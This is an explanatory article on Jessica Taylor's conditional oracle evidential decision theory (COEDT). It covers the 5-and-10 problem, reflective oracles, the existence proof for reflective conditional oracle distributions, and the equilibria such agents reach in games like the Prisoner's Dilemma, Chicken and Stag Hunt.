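# Conditional oracle EDT (COEDT): Jessica Taylor's evidential decision theory built on reflective oracles

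## The problem: judging an action you are certain not to take

Conditional oracle EDT (COEDT) is a formal theory of rational choice. For each available action, an agent that follows it works out how good the result is on average given that it takes that action, then takes the action with the highest average. The theory's distinguishing feature is a conditional oracle, an idealised device that supplies these averages even for actions the agent is certain not to take. Jessica Taylor proposed COEDT in a 2018 forum post, *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. COEDT tries to repair an older theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), and the "5 and 10" puzzle shows why EDT needs repair.

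### Two ways of scoring an action

An outcome's utility is a number that measures how good it is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities an agent should use to find the action with the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities of the outcomes conditional on the agent taking the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probabilities they would have if an outside intervention set the action without changing the action's causes.

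A small example separates the two. Suppose a gene always leads to heart disease and also gives people a taste for late-night walks, while the walks themselves do no harm. Of the people who walk, 80% carry the gene; of those who stay in, 20% do. The disease costs 100 units of utility and a walk is worth 5. An EDT agent scores walking at 5 − 80 = −75 and staying in at −20, so it stays in. A CDT agent reasons that a walk cannot change its genes. If g is its probability of carrying the gene, walking scores 5 − 100g and staying in scores −100g, and walking wins by 5 whatever g is. (Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already knows its own tastes learns nothing about its genes from the walk, and so should walk too.)

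Fusco, a philosopher, writes the two scores in a common form, where S runs over the possible states of the world and V is the value of taking action A in state S:

EDT: sum over S of P(S | A) × V(A and S)

CDT: sum over S of P_A(S) × V(A and S)

Both formulas start from the agent's ordinary probabilities and suppose that it takes A. EDT does this by conditioning, which discards every possibility in which the agent does something else and scales up the rest until their probabilities sum to 1. CDT uses what philosophers call imaging, which moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the nearest possibility in which the agent does A. The difference becomes important when A has probability 0, because conditioning then has no probability left to scale up, while imaging still keeps the total at 1.

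### The 5-and-10 problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the traditional picture, in which an agent is separate from its environment and acts on it from outside. Such an agent would not give probability 0 to an action it is still considering. A program running inside the world it reasons about has no such separation. Its model of the world includes the program itself, and may well include a prediction of its next action, which could give probability 0 to an action it is still considering.

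Now put a $5 bill and a $10 bill in front of such an agent and let it take one. The case has no gene in it and no catch of any kind, and more money is better. The universe is deterministic and the agent knows its own source code. Suppose its world model gives probability 1 to its taking the $5. To score the $10 bill, an EDT agent needs

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10) = 0 / 0.

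If the agent is certain it won't take the $10, the conditional probability of any outcome given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined. This probability x only has to satisfy x × 0 = 0, which every x does, so any estimate for the $10 is consistent with the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the agent's procedure assumes that taking the $10 yields nothing. The agent then scores the $5 at 5 and the $10 at 0, so it takes the $5, as it predicted. The false estimate thus keeps the probability of taking the $10 at 0, and as long as that probability is 0, nothing forces the agent to correct the estimate.

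Learning from experience does not obviously help. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version of the problem for an agent built on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. A single trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets about what happens if the agent takes $5 and what happens if it takes $10. Such a market normally weeds out a false belief by making the trader who backs it lose money. This trader cannot lose, because its bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 never count, since the agent never takes the $10.

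Taylor also describes the difficulty as an endless loop. An ideal EDT agent would construct every possible world and then keep those in which it takes a given action. But each world contains a running copy of the agent, which is also constructing every possible world. Ending the loop requires selecting a fixed point, a set of beliefs and a choice that are consistent with each other, such as "I always take the $5, and the $10 is worthless."

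### Why CDT returns an answer, and what is odd about it

A CDT agent takes the $10. The worlds it imagines also contain copies of its own algorithm, but they don't create the same loop, because the intervention determines which bill the agent takes and the copy's output has no effect. The world model can therefore ignore the copy. The agent also never divides by the probability of its own action, so both bills always get a defined score. Taylor claims this only for problems with one agent and no predictors, since the output of a second copy of the algorithm elsewhere in the world would matter.

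The drawback of CDT's answer lies in how it treats the action the agent does not take. In a deterministic universe, if the agent always takes the $10, then the laws of physics and the earlier state of the world together guarantee that it does. A world with the same past in which it takes the $5 is one where a physical law fails. Taylor worries that this failure could have important consequences besides the change of bill. Suppose the agent is a chip that could output "5" only if a transistor conducted when it should not. A world where transistors do that might differ in other ways too, but the CDT agent's estimate for the $5 assumes that it does not. This assumption is harmless when the choice is between two bills on a table, but it makes CDT's answer less satisfactory as a general account of what would have happened.

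### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

The loop in EDT is one case of a wider problem about programs that predict each other, which Taylor had already worked on at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. They can't both predict each other perfectly, because then the first would always match and the second would always mismatch. If each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

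Their solution is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves call the oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p. The oracle must return 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, at random if necessary.

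That last permission prevents the liar paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle returns 1 half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time. That probability is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle meets the conditions for all queries at once.

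They then used the reflective oracle to build CDT agents. In their example, which is close to 5-and-10, action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15. The agent has a small program E that subtracts the utility of action 0 from that of action 1, adds 1, halves the result, and outputs 1 with that probability. If $20 counts as utility 1 and $15 as 0.75, the probability is (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. Since 0.375 is below one half, the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. Asking the oracle replaces simulating the world repeatedly, which could go on forever if the world contained other agents of the same kind.

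When several such agents share a world, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. This follows from the rule for ties. An agent acts randomly only if the oracle answers its query randomly, which the oracle may do only when the two actions have equal expected utility. A player in a Nash equilibrium may mix two actions only under that same condition. In Matching Pennies, the oracle has to answer both players' queries fifty-fifty. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

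No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter, Taylor and a colleague show that the construction can be made limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right values, although the program can never determine how close they are. They use this result to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face.

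### Why an ordinary reflective oracle does not rescue EDT

A reflective oracle gives EDT the fixed point it lacked, but it may select the wrong one. Taylor suggested that the most natural way to put conditional questions to a reflective oracle would let it give any answer when the condition has probability 0, though she noted that she had not checked this. A short calculation confirms her suggestion for 5-and-10.

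Let $10 have utility 1 and $5 have utility 0.5. The agent needs to know whether its expected utility, given that it takes the $10, is above 0.5. Let M be a program that simulates the world, outputs 1 if the agent takes the $10, and otherwise outputs the result of a fair coin flip. Because the coin gives 1 with probability one half, only the cases where the agent takes the $10 can move M's probability of outputting 1 away from one half. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half, then takes the $10 if the answer is yes and the $5 if it is no.

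Write q for the probability that the oracle answers yes, which is also the probability that the agent takes the $10. M outputs 1 with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or 1/2 + q/2. If q is above 0, this exceeds one half, the oracle must answer yes every time, and q is 1. If q is 0, M sits exactly on the threshold, and the oracle may answer as it likes, including no every time, which keeps q at 0. So the problem has exactly two fixed points, "always take the $10" and "always take the $5", and the definition of a reflective oracle gives no reason to prefer either. (At the good fixed point the agent may hold equally baseless views about the $5, but they cost it nothing.)

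A commenter under Taylor's post suggested that an agent should take an action if its world model ever proves that the action has probability 0. The suggestion was meant for agents that reason by proof, and it may work for some of them. But someone pointed out in the same thread that if an agent with an oracle can ask whether a probability is exactly 0, the liar paradox returns. Consider an agent that takes an action if and only if its probability of taking it is exactly 0. If the probability is 0, the agent is certain to take the action, and if the probability is above 0, however small, the agent never takes it, so randomising doesn't help. A reflective oracle avoids this paradox only because it may give either answer when a probability equals the threshold it is asked about. With the threshold set at 0, it may give either answer about a program that never outputs 1, so the agent can't rely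 on it to detect a probability of 0.

### The $5 fixed point does not survive a tremble

Taylor arrived at the repair through an argument against EDT. On September 19, 2018, Christiano (2018) argued for EDT in *EDT vs CDT*. Taylor commented that the post had left out the 5-and-10 argument for CDT, which people at MIRI often discussed but which, as far as she knew, no one had written up. Christiano conceded the omission at the start of his September 30 follow-up, *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), subtitled "Conditioning on the impossible". Taylor's post most likely appeared the same day. It quotes her comment in full and then reports something she noticed while writing the comment or afterward.

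She observed that the $5 fixed point is extremely unstable. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the $10. The fraction that was 0/0 is now one billionth divided by one billionth, which is 1, so the agent correctly expects $10 from taking the $10. The estimate is exact for any positive probability, however small, and undefined only at zero. At the $10 fixed point, if the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the $5, it learns that the $5 is worth $5 and still takes the $10.

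The obvious way to exploit this is to make the agent explore by trying every action now and then. Taylor counts exploration among the existing solutions to 5-and-10, alongside CDT's interventions and a proof-based form of updateless decision theory that evaluates the untaken action in mathematical models where false statements hold. But an exploring agent sometimes takes the $5, and this kind of choice is a serious problem when the action is dangerous rather than merely worse. Taylor wanted the accurate estimates without the occasional bad choice. Her approach considers situations in which every answer the oracle might give has positive probability, lets the unwanted probabilities shrink towards 0, and accepts only the fixed points that such a series approaches.

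In game theory, Reinhard Selten made a similar move in 1975, when he introduced trembling-hand perfect equilibrium to rule out Nash equilibria that hold up only because certain actions have probability exactly 0. Suppose two players each choose Top or Bottom, and each gets 1 if both choose Top and nothing otherwise. Both choosing Bottom is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. But if there is any chance e that the other player slips and chooses Top, then Top is worth e and Bottom is worth 0, so Bottom is no longer a best response. Both choosing Top passes Selten's test, which requires every player's strategy to remain a best response throughout some sequence of slip probabilities that shrink to 0.

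Taylor calls her condition similar to Selten's, and the two are close in 5-and-10, where taking the $5 corresponds to Bottom. In Selten's version the players make the mistakes, whereas in COEDT the oracle does, giving very slightly wrong answers about itself along the approaching series. The condition excludes a fixed point like "always take the $5" because it has no near-equilibria close by once every answer is possible. It doesn't require that the system return to the fixed point after a small disturbance.

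## Building the oracle and the agent, step by step

The construction in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* starts from a finite set of programs. Each program may flip coins and ask the oracle about programs in the set, but no others, and it must always halt and output 0 or 1. For 5-and-10, three programs are enough: one that simulates the world, the agent itself, and one that outputs the opposite of the agent's output.

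### Random tables of answers

A query names four programs, m1, n1, m2 and n2. It asks which of these two conditional probabilities is greater:

P(m1 = 1 | n1 = 1) or P(m2 = 1 | n2 = 1)

A conditional oracle is a complete table of answers to such queries. Each entry is 1 if the first probability is greater and 0 if the second is greater. With three programs, there are 3^4 = 81 possible queries and therefore 2^81 possible tables, or about 2.4 × 10^24.

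A single table always gives the same answer to the same query, but the liar paradox shows that some queries need a random answer. Taylor therefore makes the choice of table random, using a conditional oracle distribution (COD), which is a probability distribution over all the tables. One table is drawn from the COD, and every program uses it. The probabilities in a query are taken over both this draw and any coins the programs flip.

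The world program contains a copy of the agent, and the copy has to take the same action as the agent program does when it runs by itself. The two always agree because they look up the same entry in the table the programs share.

This construction covers only a finite set of programs, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle covers every program at once. Taylor left open whether a conditional oracle could do the same.

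### What counts as a correct answer

Suppose the table comes from a COD called Q. That settles how likely each program is to output 1, and so it settles the correct answers to the queries. Let R be another COD. In Taylor's terms, Q "weakly leads to" R if R gives the answers that are correct about Q. For every query, this means:

- If P(m1 = 1 and n1 = 1) × P(n2 = 1) > P(m2 = 1 and n2 = 1) × P(n1 = 1), then R answers 1 with certainty.
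- If the left side is less than the right side, then R answers 0 with certainty.

Q supplies all the probabilities in the inequality. If the two sides are equal, R may give either answer, at random if necessary.

When n1 and n2 both have a positive chance of outputting 1, dividing both sides by P(n1 = 1) × P(n2 = 1) gives back the comparison of conditional probabilities. The multiplied form never divides by 0, but it doesn't yet constrain R when a condition is impossible. If n1 never outputs 1, the left side is 0 because m1 and n1 never both output 1, and the right side is 0 because P(n1 = 1) is one of its factors. Neither rule applies, so R can give any answer. The agent could therefore still always take the $5, as it can with an ordinary reflective oracle.

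### Limits and averages

A COD is fully mixed if it gives every table a probability above 0. Such CODs exist because there are finitely many tables. Under a fully mixed COD, the agent has some chance of taking each action, since some tables lead it to one action and some to the other.

Taylor uses these CODs to settle the cases that the inequality leaves open. She accepts R as a set of answers about Q only if some sequence of fully mixed CODs Q1, Q2, Q3, ... approaches Q and a matching sequence R1, R2, R3, ... approaches R, where each Qn weakly leads to Rn. One way to build the first sequence is to mix Q with a 1% chance of drawing a table uniformly at random, then a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. At each stage, the conditional probabilities exist and the inequality determines which answers are correct. If those answers converge as the extra randomness shrinks, their limit is acceptable for Q.

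In the final step, Taylor takes the convex hull of the CODs this procedure accepts, which adds every weighted average of them. Q "leads to" every COD in the resulting set. Her first theorem is that a fully mixed Q leads to exactly the CODs it weakly leads to, so the limits and averages make no difference in that case. Her second is that leading to R always implies weakly leading to R, so the limits and averages never admit a COD that the inequality ruled out.

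Taylor added the averages because her existence proof needs them, and said she had not proved whether the limits already included them. A small example shows that they sometimes don't. Suppose n never outputs 1 under Q, and different series approaching Q can give P(m = 1 | n = 1) any value between 0 and 1. One query is whether this probability is above 1/4, and another is whether it is above 3/4. At each stage of a series the probability has a single value, so the correct answers are "no" to both, "yes" to the first only, or "yes" to both. At most one answer can be random, and only when the value is exactly 1/4 or 3/4. No series therefore produces a COD that answers both queries fifty-fifty, but averaging "no to both" with "yes to both" does. The averaging step thus lets a COD blend answers that different series of small errors would justify.

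A COD is reflective if it leads to itself. Roughly, this means that it answers questions about itself correctly, even when they condition on an event with probability 0.

Abram Demski, writing as abramdemski (2018) in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, reports using Taylor's framework to remove one assumption from an argument that CDT and EDT should recommend the same actions. The original argument assumed that the agent tries every action with some minimum probability. Defining conditional probabilities as limits of this kind makes that assumption unnecessary.

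### Why a reflective COD exists

Taylor's third theorem states that every finite set of programs of this kind has a reflective COD. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns rules that assign to each point in a space a set of points in the same space. The theorem guarantees that some point belongs to its own set if four conditions hold:

1. The space is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points).
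2. The rule never assigns an empty set.
3. Every set it assigns is convex.
4. The rule has a closed graph: if a series of points approaches x, and a series of points from their assigned sets approaches y, then y is in the set assigned to x.

The simplest example is the liar program, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about it. The conditional query compares the liar's chance of outputting 1 with a fair coin's, under a condition that always holds. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below one half, the correct answer is 1, and the rule sends q to 1. If q is above one half, the rule sends it to 0. If q is exactly one half, either answer is acceptable, so the rule assigns the whole interval from 0 to 1.

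The graph of this rule is a horizontal line at height 1, a horizontal line at height 0, and a vertical line joining them at q = 1/2. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, and the vertical line meets it at q = 1/2. If the rule assigned only the two endpoints there, the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no fixed point. The third condition rules out such jumps.

For CODs, the points are lists of probabilities that sum to 1, and these form a closed, bounded and convex space. The averaging step makes the assigned sets convex. To show that these sets are never empty, Taylor takes any COD and mixes in a smaller and smaller share of a fully mixed one. Each mixture weakly leads to at least one COD, because each query's answer can be set independently. Since these CODs lie in a bounded space, some of them form a sequence that converges to an acceptable COD. The graph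 is closed because acceptable answers are defined as limits, though Taylor has to check that averaging keeps it closed.

An earlier forum post, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, applied the same mathematics to ordinary reflective oracles. It found that the map from a game's details to the set of equilibria its players can reach is a Kakutani map, which is much like a continuous function.

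The theorem guarantees that there is at least one reflective COD. It doesn't say how to find one, and there may be many.

### The agent takes the $10

The agent itself is short. Let U be the world program, which contains the agent and outputs 1 or 0 as the agent's utility. (For a utility of 0.7, U outputs 1 with probability 0.7.) The expected utility of an action is then the probability that U outputs 1 given that action. If A is the agent's program and O is the oracle, the whole agent is:

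A = O(U, A, U, 1 − A)

The agent A queries the oracle to find out whether U is more likely to output 1 given that A outputs 1 than given that A outputs 0, and outputs the answer as its action.

For 5-and-10, let action 1 be taking the $10, with utility 1, and let action 0 be taking the $5, with utility 0. Taylor's fourth theorem is that the agent takes the $10 with probability 1 under every reflective COD. To see why, start with any fully mixed COD, and let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10. Some tables answer its query with 1 and others with 0, so p is strictly between 0 and 1. The two sides of the inequality are:

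Left: P(U = 1 and A = 1) × P(A = 0) = p × (1 − p)

Right: P(U = 1 and A = 0) × P(A = 1) = 0 × p = 0

The left side is greater however small p is, so the correct answer is 1. This is the multiplied form of comparing a conditional probability of 1 with one of 0. Every fully mixed COD therefore leads only to CODs that answer 1 with certainty. Limits of such CODs also answer 1 with certainty, and so do averages of those limits. A reflective COD is such an average, so the agent always takes the $10.

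The agent takes the $5 only in the approaching series of fully mixed CODs. In Taylor's post, these nearby situations are the closest thing COEDT has to counterfactuals. One can also picture the agent as learning from an infinite sequence of other agents, each exploring less than the one before.

### Three or more actions

A query has only two possible answers, so Taylor splits an agent with more than two actions into a chain of two-action agents. The first agent either takes the first action or passes control to the second, which either takes the second action or passes control on, and so on. In a three-action problem, the second agent chooses between the two remaining actions.

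A chain like this could fail if the first agent expects the second to choose badly and so never passes control. The second agent's choice then has no effect, so it has no reason to choose well. Nash equilibria in games with several moves often have this defect. Taylor argued that fully mixed CODs prevent it because they always give the first agent some chance of passing control. In her fifth theorem, she adds a $15 bill to the problem, with utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 for the $5, $10 and $15, and states that the chain takes the $15 under every reflective COD.

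This is easy to confirm if the first agent's own option is the $15, because taking the bill is worth exactly 1 and passing is worth at most 1/2, whatever the second agent does. Every fully mixed COD therefore gives the same answer, as in the two-bill case. The result is less certain for other orders, and Taylor later added a note to her post saying that the chain sometimes has a problem.

### A threat with probability 0

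Her counterexample, from a comment, uses the same three utilities. The first agent either takes 0 or passes, and the second chooses between 1/2 and 1. The first should pass and the second should choose 1. Some reflective CODs produce this result, but others make the second agent choose 1/2.

The second agent's program outputs a choice even when the first agent has not passed control to it, and its query conditions on that output. Its estimate therefore depends on what the first agent tends to do when the second makes each choice. Consider a fully mixed COD with these probabilities:

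| Second agent's choice | Chance that the first agent takes 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.495 |

Given these numbers, the second agent should choose 1/2. It is as if the first agent had threatened to take 0 if the second chose 1. The threat is irrational because taking 0 is the first agent's worst option.

The threat still works as the errors shrink. Let e be the probability that the second agent chooses 1, so that e replaces the 0.01 in the table while the 0.9 stays the same. As e approaches 0, the second agent compares 0.1 with (1 − e)/2, which approaches 0.5, so it still prefers 1/2. The first agent compares 0 with a positive number, so it passes, and its total chance of taking 0 is 0.9e + e(1 − e), which also approaches 0. In the limit, the first agent always passes and the second always chooses 1/2. This outcome satisfies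 Taylor's definition, although the threat behind it has probability 0.

The counterexample depends on correlated errors. If the first agent took 0 with the same small probability t whatever the second chose, the second would compare 1 − t with (1 − t)/2 and choose 1. But a fully mixed COD only has to give every table nonzero probability, so it can give more to tables in which both agents err.

Offering the $10 first doesn't help either. Suppose the first agent almost always takes the $10, and when it passes, the second takes the $5 nine times out of ten. Passing is then worth 0.1 and taking the $10 is worth 0.5, so the first agent never passes in the limit. Suppose also that the second agent hardly ever outputs "$5" except when the first passes. Its expected utility is then close to 0 given "$5" and slightly above 0.5 given "$15", so it is set to take the $15 but never gets the chance. This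 is close to the defect that Taylor thought fully mixed CODs would prevent. Only the $15 is safe to offer first, but to choose that order the designer must already know which action is best, which leaves little need for the oracle.

Taylor suggested replacing the chain with queries that can return more than two answers. A commenter proposed a similar change to make the definition neater. The oracle would take two programs, m and n, that each take an action a as input, and it would return the action with the highest P(m(a) = 1 | n(a) = 1). This would fix the three-bill problem because a single agent would compare all three bills at once, and under any fully mixed COD their values would be exactly 0, 1/2 and 1.

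The repair works only when the chain artificially splits one choice. If an agent really makes two decisions at different times, or two agents with the same goal each make one, no single query can replace them. Taylor considered the problem serious in both cases. Conditional oracles ensure that an agent can estimate the value of an action it never takes, but the estimate may depend on other agents behaving absurdly in the rare cases where it does take it. Later discussion raised the possibility of a stricter rule that would make agents avoid clearly worse actions even in those cases. Such a rule would remove the threat to take 0, but COEDT does not include it.

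Another commenter praised the result but was sceptical of any decision theory that takes a black box as an input, though they called this a personal hang-up that should not stop Taylor from exploring the idea. The three-action example gives the doubt some force, because the same chain of agents gets 1 under one reflective COD and 1/2 under another, and the agents' programs don't determine which one they will consult.

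## Working out what several COEDT agents do in a game

When several COEDT agents share a world, they all look up their answers in the same table, which can correlate their choices. Suppose a COD gives two tables equal probability, one under which both players cooperate and one under which both defect. Each player cooperates half the time, but their choices always match. This is because the table is a common cause of both choices, not because either player influences the other. With two players and two actions each, every joint distribution over the four outcomes comes from some COD.

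A COEDT agent takes this correlation into account because its own action is evidence about which table the COD picked, and so about what the other player does.

### When every outcome is possible

A follow-up to Taylor's post worked out which joint distributions such agents can play, as long as every outcome has a positive probability. It calls a distribution of this kind a fully mixed conditional equilibrium if, for every player i and any two of that player's actions a and b,

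E(U_i | i plays a) = E(U_i | i plays b).

In other words, each player expects the same utility from all of its actions.

The post proves that for every fully mixed conditional equilibrium, some reflective COD makes the agents play it. All the players' comparisons are ties, so any answer is correct, including the COD's random ones. The post also proves that a COD is not reflective if it gives every outcome a positive probability without producing such an equilibrium. Some player would then have a better and a worse action, and a reflective COD would always answer with the better one, but this COD sometimes gives the other.

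The theorems don't cover distributions in which some outcome has probability 0, and these include every case where the players act predictably. The conditional utilities there depend on which series of fully mixed CODs approaches the distribution, and the post did not attempt a complete description. Taylor's definition does settle many cases. A limit of fully mixed conditional equilibria is always an equilibrium, because the rule in her existence proof has a closed graph. A predictable outcome is also an equilibrium if some series of fully mixed CODs approaches it while every player strictly prefers its own part in it. (For three or more actions, this assumes a single query that compares them all, which avoids the failure of chained agents.)

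### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent defects.

A COEDT agent's choice depends on the joint distribution. The table below gives three examples, where CD means the first player cooperates and the second defects. The values are the same for both players.

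| CC | CD | DC | DD | Expected utility given C | Expected utility given D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the top row, a player who cooperates meets a cooperator three quarters of the time and expects 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. A player who defects meets a cooperator a quarter of the time and expects 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. The expected payoffs are equal, so this is a fully mixed conditional equilibrium.

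In the middle row, both players usually cooperate, and when one defects by mistake, the other usually does too. Defecting is therefore evidence that the other player is defecting, so cooperating is better. If the three error probabilities shrink in proportion, the value of defecting stays at 1.18 while the value of cooperating approaches 2. In the bottom row, both players usually defect, but each independently cooperates by mistake 10% of the time. Defecting is better there and remains better as the errors become rarer. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

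Cooperation depends on the agents' errors being correlated. If each agent independently departs from mutual cooperation 10% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.8. COEDT still allows mutual cooperation, because its definition requires only one suitable series. In 5-and-10, taking the $10 was better under every series, so requiring only one did no harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the better action depends on the series, and COEDT doesn't specify which series the agents should expect.

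### Chicken and Stag Hunt

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The follow-up post reports a line of equilibria in which both players expect 4. It adds that both would expect 4.05 if each went straight 10% of the time, but that this is not an equilibrium. The payoffs given here are inferred from those figures and reproduce them. A driver gets 4 for swerving whatever the other does, 5 for going straight if the other swerves, and 0 if they crash.

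For a driver to be indifferent, going straight must also be worth 4, so the other driver must swerve in four fifths of the cases where the first goes straight. If a crash has probability c, each outcome with exactly one driver going straight has probability 4c, and both swerve with probability 1 − 9c. The line consists of these distributions for c from 0 to 1/9.

If each driver independently goes straight 10% of the time, each expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. This is the highest expected payoff they can each get if they choose independently with the same probability. But going straight then has an expected payoff of 4.5 and swerving only 4, so both would rather go straight, and the second theorem rules this out.

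The two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight are also equilibria, although not on the line. With small independent errors, both drivers strictly prefer what they are doing. The driver going straight expects nearly 5 and would get 4 by swerving, while the other expects 4 and would get almost nothing by going straight.

Stag Hunt has a similar pattern. Each hunter can catch a hare alone or join a stag hunt that succeeds only if both take part. The post reports many equilibria in which both hunters expect a payoff of 1, and a separate one in which both hunt the stag. These payoffs make sense if a hare is worth 1 regardless of what the other hunter does. Hunting the stag must then also have an expected payoff of 1 in a fully mixed equilibrium, so only the separate equilibrium does better. COEDT allows this best outcome, but it also allows both hunters to hunt hares.

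### Evidential and dependency equilibria

Taylor had looked for this kind of equilibrium concept three years before COEDT. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a workshop on May 9, 2015, where she and five others tried to extend EDT to games. They defined an "evidential equilibrium" as a limit of distributions in which the conditional probabilities exist, and noted that mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one.

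A commenter objected that the definition reduced to a much simpler property. An outcome would qualify whenever, for each alternative action, the other player had some reply that left the deviator no better off, because one could pair each deviation, which has tiny probability, with the reply that is worst for the deviator. The response conceded that the definition was probably wrong and proposed counting only distributions in which every outcome has positive probability and every player maximises conditional expected utility, along with the limits of such distributions. A later edit said that this seemed wrong too, without explaining why. One possible reason is that in Chicken, the outcomes where one driver swerves and the other goes straight are Nash equilibria but not limits of this kind.

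The workshop also considered drawing one deterministic oracle for all players to share, as a COD does. The players in this setup still asked causal questions, so each ignored the correlation between its own action and the others'. The participants suspected that different questions would lead to other equilibria but ran out of time before finding them. COEDT's conditional queries are such questions.

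The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already published a very similar idea in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), where he wanted to show that cooperation could be rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In a dependency equilibrium, players maximise conditional expected utility under a joint distribution that may correlate their choices. Spohn also encountered conditional probabilities of the form 0/0 and likewise dealt with them by taking limits of distributions in which every outcome is possible.

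For distributions in which every outcome is possible, *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) states the condition for a dependency equilibrium as an equation: each player's expected payoff, conditional on its choice, is the same for every choice. The follow-up post uses the same condition, so a fully mixed conditional equilibrium is the same as a dependency equilibrium in which every outcome is possible.

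Spohn's results therefore apply to COEDT agents as well. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, he found two curves of equilibria. On one of them, for any x between 0 and 1, the probabilities are

CC: x(1 + x)/2

CD and DC: x(1 − x)/2 each

DD: (1 − x)(2 − x)/2

and both players expect 1 + x. The curve runs from mutual defection at x = 0 to mutual cooperation at x = 1, and the distribution with 3/8 and 1/8 is its midpoint. The other curve crosses it there and contains unequal equilibria. At one end, CC, DC and DD each have probability 1/3, so the first player expects 2 and the second only 1.

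Larger games can have many more equilibria. Portakal and Sturmfels show that for three players with two actions each and typical payoffs, the equations for dependency equilibria have a four-dimensional set of solutions, though some solutions may not be valid probabilities. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies cases between Nash equilibria, where players choose independently, and dependency equilibria. In these cases, a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on each other, a restriction that COEDT does not impose.

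### Where the definitions differ

The two theories no longer match when some outcomes have probability 0. In the earlier game, two players each choose Top or Bottom and get 1 only if both choose Top. Spohn observes that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, including the one where both players choose Bottom. Top is worth more than Bottom whenever errors are possible, but if the errors are independent, the difference disappears in the limit, and Spohn compares only the limits. COEDT compares the utilities before taking the limit, so its agents always choose Top. Therefore, not every dependency equilibrium is a COEDT equilibrium.

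*Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) treats these cases differently. It requires the conditional payoffs to become equal in the limit, and it allows the sequence approaching an equilibrium to contain points that are not probability distributions, with negative or even complex entries. Under this definition, the Prisoner's Dilemma has four predictable equilibria, including the two in which one player cooperates and the other defects. COEDT excludes those two because a defector expects at least 1 under any fully mixed COD, while a cooperator whose opponent nearly always defects expects close to 0.

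Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense", because each player's choice seems to depend on the other's, which would require a causal loop. He replies that correlated choices may have a common cause in the players' decision situations, meaning their beliefs, desires and intentions. In COEDT, the shared table is a common cause by construction, but this doesn't show whether real agents have anything that plays the same role.

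Cooperation requires both a common cause and players who treat their own deviation as evidence about what the others do. Players in Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium also have a common cause, a shared device that gives them correlated recommendations. But a player who considers disobeying assumes that the others' actions stay as they are, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma such a player always defects.

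### How much can threats sustain?

Spohn's Observation 5 states that a single outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. To prove this, he gives the outcome nearly all the probability and the Nash equilibrium the rest. A player who deviates from the outcome learns that the Nash equilibrium is being played, and can expect no more than it offers. This is why mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. The same argument works for COEDT if the outcome is strictly better than the Nash equilibrium for both players.

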